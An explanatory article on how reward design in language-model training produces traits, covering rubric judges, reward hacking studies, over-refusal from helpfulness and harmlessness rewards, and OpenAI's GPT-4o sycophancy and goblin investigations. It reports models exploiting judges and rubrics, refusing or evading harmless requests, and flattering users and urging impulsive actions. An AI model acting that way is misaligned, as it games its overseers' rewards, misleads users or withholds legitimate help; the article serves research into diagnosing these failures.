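Judged strictly, answer A fails the fourth item, so it scores 0.38 and answer B scores 0.48. If the judge accepts the calculation alone, answer A rises to 0.52, and training will favour the unsafe dose. The instructions for writing rubrics call a response invalid if it lacks an essential item, but in a weighted sum other items can make up for the missing item.

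GRPO then compares the 16 totals and updates the policy, as with any other reward.

### Scoring items separately or together

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. They tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The ranges in the table cover rubrics written by two models.

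| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Single rating against a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Four general items, the same for every question | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Question-specific items, weighted sum | 25.6–29.8% | 30.3–33.3% |
| Question-specific items, single rating | 31.1–31.9% | 36.6–38.6% |

The single rating did better than the weighted sum on both tests, though the science scores varied by up to 5 points between repeated evaluations. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the items better than fixed weights do.

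The wording of the items may also have contributed. Satisfying a pitfall item is meant to count in an answer's favor in the weighted sum, but the item in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection" (the table above gives its evident intention). A judge that took this wording literally would credit an answer for omitting the warning, whereas a judge rating the whole answer is more likely to interpret the item as intended.

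The better-performing method is worse for attribution because a single rating doesn't record which items mattered. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring items separately also has a practical drawback, because it takes many calls to the judge. One call can return a verdict on every item, but the judge's impression of one item may then influence its verdicts on the others, much like the halo effect among human raters.

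### Tracing a trait to an item

With a weighted sum, the reward gap for a trait splits exactly into contributions from the items:

$$\text{reward gap} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\,\big(P_k^{\text{with}} - P_k^{\text{without}}\big)$$

P is the item's pass rate among answers to the same prompt with or without the trait. For lists in answers to the sleep question, the figures might be:

| Item | Weight | Pass rate with a list | Pass rate without | Contribution |
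|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions caffeine | 1.0 | 90% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Suggests a doctor if the problem persists | 0.7 | 60% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Has a clear structure | 0.3 | 95% | 35% | 0.09 |

Most of the 0.26-point gap comes from the two items about content. Removing the item about structure, which seems the obvious cause, would still leave a gap of 0.20. Answers with lists may cover more advice, or the judge may detect advice more easily in a list. Scoring counterfactual pairs that give the same advice as a list and as a paragraph would show which explanation is right. If the list version passes the caffeine item more often, that item partly rewards format.

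Researchers can also plot pass rates over training, but some items, such as one about bicarbonate, apply to only one question. To see a trend, researchers have to group items by what they check. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model sort 12,956 items from medical and science rubrics. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Items that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent made up 8.6%.

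After training, the pass rate for items that reward content had risen from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the other items had fallen from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers had also become much longer and contained more false claims. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of the content items but no more of the others, so the rubrics plausibly made the answers longer even without an item that directly rewards length. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave changing the balance of items to future work.

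Gunjal and colleagues did remove whole types of item, using the single-rating method. Training on essential items alone lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, and leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. They measured only overall quality, so the ablation doesn't link any type of item to a trait.

Removing one item can also have little effect if another rewards nearly the same thing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method for preventing exploitation that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best. A second version drops items with similar meanings together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same behaviour. An ablation would also need to remove similar items together.

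### Preferences that the judge brings

A judge can favour long answers, flattery or its own style regardless of the rubric. If it compares responses in pairs, it can also favour the one in a particular position, though randomising the order should largely cancel this out. *RLAR* (2026) found that policies trained with a GPT-5 judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards. The paper attributes this to the judge's preference for length, but the two kinds of reward also differ in other ways.

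Planting a preference in the reward gives clearer evidence. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of rubrics, one for following instructions and one for health. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. Logging the score and the bonus separately showed when the policy began optimizing for the bonus.

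The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it didn't learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the special format in health answers. The researchers suspect it produced these too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

They also measured how each feature related to success on the task during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers. The results for following instructions were:

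| Planted preference | Odds ratio with success | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Certain format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The health runs broadly fit this pattern. A likely reason is that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it accompanies, so the policy produces it more often and receives the bonus sooner. With only six runs, though, other differences between the features could explain the order.

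The policy started at 31.7% on a test of following instructions. Its score rose to 33.3% after training without a bonus but fell to 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus. A real judge's preferences are probably weaker than a planted bonus of 0.5. The experiment shows that a judge's preference can become a trait, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Exploiting the judge and the rubric

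Mahmoud and colleagues looked for exploitation without planting anything. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked the judge's verdicts against a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues had used, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

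Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the items that the policy had just begun to receive credit for. They then calculated the weighted share of these items that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This share could rise even if the policy weren't learning to exploit the judge, because once real progress stops, chance variation in the answers and verdicts will account for more of the new credit. The scores are better evidence. GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Each result comes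 from a single run, but two larger policies showed the same pattern in medicine with the weaker judge.

Another language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited items by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge had credited an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, as in the fourth item of the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound items into separate ones might therefore help with either judge.

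Using a more accurate judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The policy had learned to meet the rubrics' criteria, which mostly rewarded adding content.

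HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to items that reward content, so gains on it, including those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, may partly come from answers that include more content without being better.

### Kimi K2's rules

Developers seldom publish the rubrics behind widely used models, but the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) includes general ones. For tasks without a checkable answer, K2 writes several responses and then acts as its own critic, comparing them in pairs against the rubrics. The core items are clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.

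Two more rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" The other targets any sentence that explains why the response is good, which resembles the self-praise that Wang and colleagues planted. A policy could satisfy the wording of the first rule by moving the compliment to its second sentence, but the core item against flattery should still discourage this.

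The report acknowledges a potential side effect of this framework, which "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive" even when the subject is ambiguous. It adds that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty". The report doesn't measure either tendency or include an ablation, so attributing them to the rubric is still a hypothesis.

The report gives two reasons. First, the core rubric asks for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice, which could well discourage hedging. Second, the report says the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", but neither of the two published rules mentions disclaimers or hedging. The closer one prohibits explaining why a response is good, which is almost the opposite of admitting doubt. The critic may have applied that rule too broadly, or the rules used in training may have been more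 detailed than the published ones.

The critic is another possible source. Its developers first trained it on preference datasets, and during reinforcement learning it could weigh most of the rubrics against its "internal priors". Reward models trained on human comparisons often favour confident text, and K2's critic could have learned the same preference before it received any rubric. One could test these explanations by removing one rule at a time from the critic's prompt and having it compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers.

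The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a wider use of judge models, which assess responses for qualities such as helpfulness and an appropriate level of detail. The judges use several alternative rubrics to reduce reward hacking and overfitting to a single set of preferences. Tracing a trait in a model trained this way would require a record of which rubric the judge applied to each response.

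### Tracing a judge's preference to its source

For a learned reward model, the second step of an attribution is to search the comparisons the model was trained on. A judge's verdict can't be traced to a single dataset, because it depends on the judge's prompt, the wording of the rubric items and the judge's own training.

The prompt is the easiest to check, because one can edit it and score the same responses again. For example, *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs its judge to "Require substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap". If deleting that sentence changes which answers pass, the judge responds to tone or headings when it isn't instructed to ignore them.

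When a language model wrote the rubric items, its instructions are another possible source of a trait. The prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate rubrics includes a sample optional item, which is that the response states "The final answer is (B)" or similar. If a policy trained on these rubrics began to end its answers that way, the habit might come from the rubric-writing model copying this one example into thousands of rubrics.

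Changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed can help separate their effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges. HealthBench scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and from 22.0% to 25.4% without them. They didn't report whether the policies' style changed with the judge, which tracing a trait would require. If a trait disappears when a judge from another developer is used, the original judge is the likely source. If it persists, the cause could be the rubric or a preference that both judges share.

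The last place to look is the judge's own training, where its preferences may come from human comparisons, demonstrations or the outputs of other models. If the judge is an open model, researchers can at least compare checkpoints from before and after its preference training. Outsiders can measure the preferences of a closed model such as GPT-4o mini but can't trace them any further.

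## Over-refusal and the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A composite reward with just two terms, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, can cause it even when each term is reasonable on its own. The same two terms can also make a model evasive, so that it answers any sensitive question with a stock phrase or a suggestion to see a professional.

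### Two sets of comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. From these comparisons, the reward model learned to prefer the less harmful reply. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

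Suppose a crowdworker asks how to get revenge on a neighbour. One reply is "I can't answer that", and the other explains why revenge tends to backfire and suggests a mediator. Neither is harmful, but a crowdworker asked to pick the more harmful reply will probably pick the second, because it discusses the subject. The flat refusal is then recorded as the better reply. Since each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the later turns also contained few good answers to difficult requests. Bai and colleagues write that models could learn from this data what not to do, but got no guidance on how to respond instead.

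Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated answers to all remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Compared with the scores in the comparison data, one such policy scored in the upper tail for harmlessness but in the ordinary range for helpfulness. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Recognising and refusing a sensitive request is probably much easier to learn than helping.

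Bai and colleagues also measured how strongly the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflict. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did significantly worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Reward models trained on a mixture could learn both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a mixed reward model may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching standard. If so, it will mistakenly apply the harmlessness standard to a harmless question that looks like a provocation.

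They partly remedied this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This changes how often the policy trains on each kind of answer but leaves the reward model's scoring unchanged. A developer tracing over-refusal therefore has to check the mix of training prompts as well as the reward.

### Changing what counts as harmless

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic study, traced the evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses. The trait was largely a faithful reflection of their preferences, but the task itself had produced those preferences.

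The new method kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a language model's. In the first stage, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer according to a written principle and revises it. Developers then fine-tune a model on the revisions. In the second stage, a language model compares pairs of new answers according to one of 16 principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. One principle favours the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and such a person would seldom say only "I can't answer that".

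Bai and colleagues report that the resulting policy was "virtually never evasive" and illustrate this with sample answers. They also changed the instructions for the crowdworkers who compared the finished policies, asking them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of the policy trained on the older human comparisons fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that this policy was becoming more evasive, which its reward model rewarded.

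The study can't show which of three changes removed the evasiveness: the labels came from a language model instead of people, the criterion was different, and the policy started from fine-tuning on revised answers that were already rarely evasive. Training for too long on the new reward also made policies overly harsh or led them to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

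### Weights, switches and constraints

Developers who score helpfulness and safety separately have to combine the two scores. For example, the prompt "How do thieves usually steal parked cars?" might come from a worried owner, a novelist or a thief. The table gives invented helpfulness scores (h) and safety scores (s) for three replies to this prompt, along with the weighted sum r = h + ws at three values of the weight w.

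| Reply | h | s | Total, w = 0.25 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 4.10 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.90 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.75 |

The instructions rank first when w is below about 0.42, the overview ranks first between about 0.42 and 3, and the refusal ranks first above 3. A developer who raises w to stop dangerous answers to other prompts can therefore cause refusals to this one, even though neither score has changed.

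*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models, describes a switch between two reward models:

$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the prompt about car thieves has the tag, only the safety score counts, and the refusal scores highest. If it doesn't, all three replies clear the threshold, so only the helpfulness score counts, and the instructions score highest. The overview is the best compromise, but it doesn't score highest in either case. The threshold is also a weak safeguard because it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set, though 89% of the responses below it were unsafe.

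With GPT-4 as the judge, the final Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time on prompts testing safety and helpfulness. That overall win rate doesn't show how often the model refused harmless requests. The first step in tracing those refusals would be to check whether similar training prompts had the safety tag, because helpfulness can't offset a refusal's safety score on a tagged prompt.

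Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, let the weight adjust itself. Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each reply safe or unsafe. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned the harmlessness rankings and the labels. Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost c below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective as

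$$\mathbb{E}\big[h - \lambda\,(c - d)\big]$$

The multiplier λ plays the part of w. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, updates it by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where α is a learning rate and J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The weight on safety rises while the policy is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough. Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid the overemphasis on one objective that a fixed weight can cause.

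Suppose the cost in the example is 1 − s. With a limit of 0.25, the most helpful policy that meets it gives the overview about 92% of the time and the instructions 8% of the time. With a limit of 0.1, it gives the overview half the time and refuses the other half. A strict limit can therefore cause over-refusal even when a helpful and fairly safe answer is available. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a refusal also allows the policy to give a harmful answer elsewhere and still meet the limit. In a real run, one λ applies to all prompts, so many dangerous prompts can raise it enough to make refusal the highest-scoring reply to a harmless prompt.

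Dai and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, and human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. The method also balanced the two aims better than a fixed combination of them did. But average helpfulness can rise while refusals of borderline requests become more common. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that address the weakness of relying on an average. One requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

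### Rewarding the right kind of answer

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) specifies what a good refusal contains. It distinguishes three target behaviours, which are a hard refusal, a soft refusal and compliance. A soft refusal suits a message from someone considering suicide, for example. A language model checks the reply against short propositions, and the target determines how each one counts. Judgemental, threatening and insulting language have propositions of their own, and a mention of the safety policy is undesirable whatever the target. In its simplest form, such a reward adds the weighted results to a helpfulness score:

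$$r = h + \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j$$

Here φⱼ is the result for proposition j. Suppose matching the target adds 1 point. If the target for the question about car thieves is refusal, the flat refusal scores 1.10 and beats both answers. If the target is compliance, the instructions score 1.95 and the overview 1.70. As with Llama 2's switch, the outcome depends largely on how the prompt is classified, so over-refusal may come from a wrong target rather than a wrong weight. The itemised results make it easier to find which rule favoured a refusal.

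Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that judging the request is the underlying mistake. OpenAI's o3, which learned to refuse by this approach, gave full technical details when a user asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic material. When the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, it refused to give the same information. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, with

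$$r = h \times s$$

where both scores run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining and a safe alternative.

For the three replies about car thieves, the products are 0.10, 0.56 and 0.19. The overview scores highest by a wide margin, without a tag or a weight. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing explicitly allows broad overviews of this kind. But the formula can still favour too much caution. Suppose a polite refusal that offers advice on preventing theft scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a product of 0.50. If the safety grader lowered the overview's score from 0.8 to 0.7, its product would fall to 0.49, below the refusal's. Multiplying the scores also means we can't divide the reward gap into separate contributions from helpfulness and safety, as we could with a sum.

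Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. Safe-completion training made the model safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and ambiguous ones.

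Most of the gain therefore came on prompts where declining was usually right. The scale gives a flat refusal 1 point and a refusal with concrete alternatives up to 3, so a model can raise its score a lot without answering more requests. Some of the gain may still reflect less over-refusal, because the classifier that sorted the prompts tended to label ambiguous ones malicious.

People made similar judgements on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

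| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are the better evidence about the effect of training, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological risks, including harmless lookalikes, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about 0.5 points without making the smaller model less safe. Yuan and colleagues give one result for the whole set, so the improvement on the lookalikes is unknown. GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts were also less serious than o3's, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

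*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in post-training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. This shift makes over-refusal harder to measure, because a fireworks technician who asks for figures and receives only safety advice has still not received an answer.

### Opposite preferences in the data

When a single reward model learns both helpfulness and harmlessness from mixed comparisons, the balance between them depends on the datasets in the mixture. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers a response's win rate by 14 points, whereas in Chatbot Arena, refusals carry the 31-point penalty mentioned earlier.

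The two groups may have had similar values but judged answers in different situations. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were deliberately judging harm, while Arena voters had asked the question themselves and chose the answer they liked. Arena voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual content, and the pattern held when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. In PRISM, people disliked it when a model declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points), which is a milder kind of avoidance.

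A rough calculation from the figures implies that the refusing response wins about 57% of the relevant pairs in HH-RLHF and 34.5% in Arena. If a reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it will learn the average. In an equal mixture, refusals win about 46% of the time, which gives them a small penalty of 0.17 points. They get a bonus once HH-RLHF supplies more than about 69% of the pairs. A developer could therefore change the sign of the reward for refusing just by adding more of one dataset, without anyone deciding that the model should refuse more.

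A reward model that can distinguish between prompts may learn to reward refusals of requests that resemble the provocative ones in HH-RLHF and penalise refusals elsewhere. The average difference in reward between refusing and answering could then be close to zero, even if the model still favours refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words. An audit should therefore measure the difference on those questions. *RewardBench* (2024) does something similar by testing reward models on pairs from XSTest, a set of prompts divided into requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse.

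Relabelling Arena comparisons made a reward model favour safer answers and also changed the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Developers who use Arena scores to choose between versions of a model may therefore be selecting against refusals, including justified ones.

### Refusals by current models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models rarely refuse the prompts in older over-refusal tests. Harder tests still produce refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and changing the policy's reward would not remove those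 refusals.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. On a larger set that included harmful and controversial prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% with a search for typical opening phrases of refusals, but 20.9% with a judge that read the answers. The model often began with an apology and then answered. For Opus 5, whose refusals sound more conversational, the rate was 7.0% with the search and 11.5% with the judge.

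Rates also differ enormously between subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% |

Even on the 12 prompts classed as benign, Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time. Low refusal rates can depend on how the prompts are framed. Nova Pro's rate rose to 86.7% under one alternative framing. In medicine, *HealMed* (2026) found almost no refusals across nine languages, with rates of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. It counted only answers that declined and gave no useful information, so it could have missed evasive answers.

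A general bonus for refusing probably wouldn't produce such uneven results across subjects. Deliberate restrictions on biology, in training or in a filter, more likely explain the highest refusal rates. Outsiders can't tell whether training or a filter is responsible without knowing what the developers trained on and which requests their filters blocked.

### Reward balance or supervised examples

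Over-refusal can also begin before reinforcement learning. If the demonstrations contain many refusals of alarming requests and few helpful answers to harmless requests that look similar, supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse based on a few words. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) tries to reduce false refusals at this stage. It fine-tunes 15 pretrained models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, to reflect on whether a request is safe before refusing it.

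The evidence that reward balance affects over-refusal is strongest in Anthropic's first study, because those policies had no ordinary supervised stage and changing the mix of prompts in reinforcement learning reduced over-refusal. Safe-completion training is harder to interpret. Its supervised examples teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe but limited answer, and a refusal with alternatives. The comparison with refusal training changed both these examples and the reward, so it can't show how much the reward formula h × s contributed.

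To separate the causes, a developer could measure refusals of harmless prompts before and after reinforcement learning, with any filter switched off. The developer could then train four policies, one for each combination of demonstration set (with or without the refusals) and safety weight in the reward (high or low). If removing the refusals from the demonstrations lowers the refusal rate at both weights, the demonstrations contributed to over-refusal. If lowering the safety weight reduces refusals with both demonstration sets, the reward contributed too.

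A model can keep a habit it learned from demonstrations even when other behaviour would earn more reward. Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses a harmless question 95% of the time and GRPO samples 16 answers. All 16 will be refusals 44% of the time, and if they score the same, the policy learns nothing from that group. At a refusal rate of 99%, all 16 will be refusals 85% of the time. The policy may then still refuse after training, even though answering would earn more reward. Changing the safety weight would do little until the model had seen more demonstrations of answering such questions.

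## Two OpenAI investigations that traced a trait to a reward signal

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models, because outsiders can't see the rewards and training logs behind a product such as ChatGPT. OpenAI has published two accounts of tracing a trait in ChatGPT to a reward, both without the underlying data. One concerns an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and the other concerns a habit of mentioning goblins.

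### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one updated model. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and how recent the training data was, among others. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

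In its "early assessment", OpenAI says each change may have contributed. It believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a frank one, the votes score it 1 point above, and the two weights add up to 1. If the starting model flatters 20% of the time, training at β = 10 gives:

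| Weight on votes | Reward gap for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 7% |
| 0.4 | +0.16 | 55% |

Neither reward changes between the rows, so checking each reward separately would not reveal the problem. At a weight of 0.2, the votes look harmless because flattery still becomes rarer than before training. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or the size of either reward gap.

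### How strong the GPT-4o evidence is

The update almost certainly made ChatGPT more sycophantic, since OpenAI says it did and withdrew it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. If the votes were first used as a reward in April, they can explain only the sycophancy added that month.

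It isn't entirely clear what was new in April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account of the same incident, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that OpenAI uses thumbs votes to shape its models in general. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the votes seemed to be a new influence on training, because OpenAI had been collecting them for years.

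The evidence that the vote reward in particular caused the sycophancy is weaker than many retellings suggest. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models affect novices, presents the new reward as OpenAI's explanation and omits the other changes OpenAI listed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, also state the cause more firmly than OpenAI did. They write that teams examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The reporters don't describe how the teams established this.

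OpenAI published no ablation. It may already have had most of the models needed for one, since it had tested the changes separately before combining them. Measuring sycophancy in those models would show whether the vote reward alone was enough. If no single change was enough, as OpenAI suspects, it would also have to test combinations.

The link from the reward back to the votes has no published figures either. OpenAI writes only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". That is plausible, because the person who votes usually also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that situation. A vote also rates a single answer, so it doesn't record whether the user would have preferred a franker one.

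### Why testing missed the flattery

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before deployment measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which gave it to some users and tracked thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage to compare the results. These tests could hardly expose a fault in the reward based on thumbs votes, because they relied partly on the same kind of vote.

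The A/B tests may also have made the released model more sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and tried a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing HH for release therefore meant selecting by user preference, as on Chatbot Arena. If the rejected versions were less sycophantic, some of the released model's sycophancy came from this choice, not just from the reward.

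Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

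### Finding the reward behind the goblins

The second investigation began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes the investigation. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

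OpenAI doesn't give the absolute rates behind these percentages. Bogdanovici's *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists these rates and confidence intervals among the missing information. If "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 100,000, a 175% rise would still leave it in fewer than three in 100,000.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena as confirming from its own traffic that GPT models had started using such words more often. The blogger then tried to reproduce the habit with three short prompts. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin in 60 answers, which the blogger took as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But a test this small can miss a trait that is obvious across millions of conversations. Two of the prompts also asked for a single word, and OpenAI had found the habit mainly in metaphors.

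After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected an optional personality called "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in its other responses.

This narrowed OpenAI's search, but it didn't show that a reward was the cause. The personality's system prompt called for "playful use of language", which could lead the model to mention goblins without any special training. Users who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

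OpenAI then tested the link between reward and behaviour directly. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

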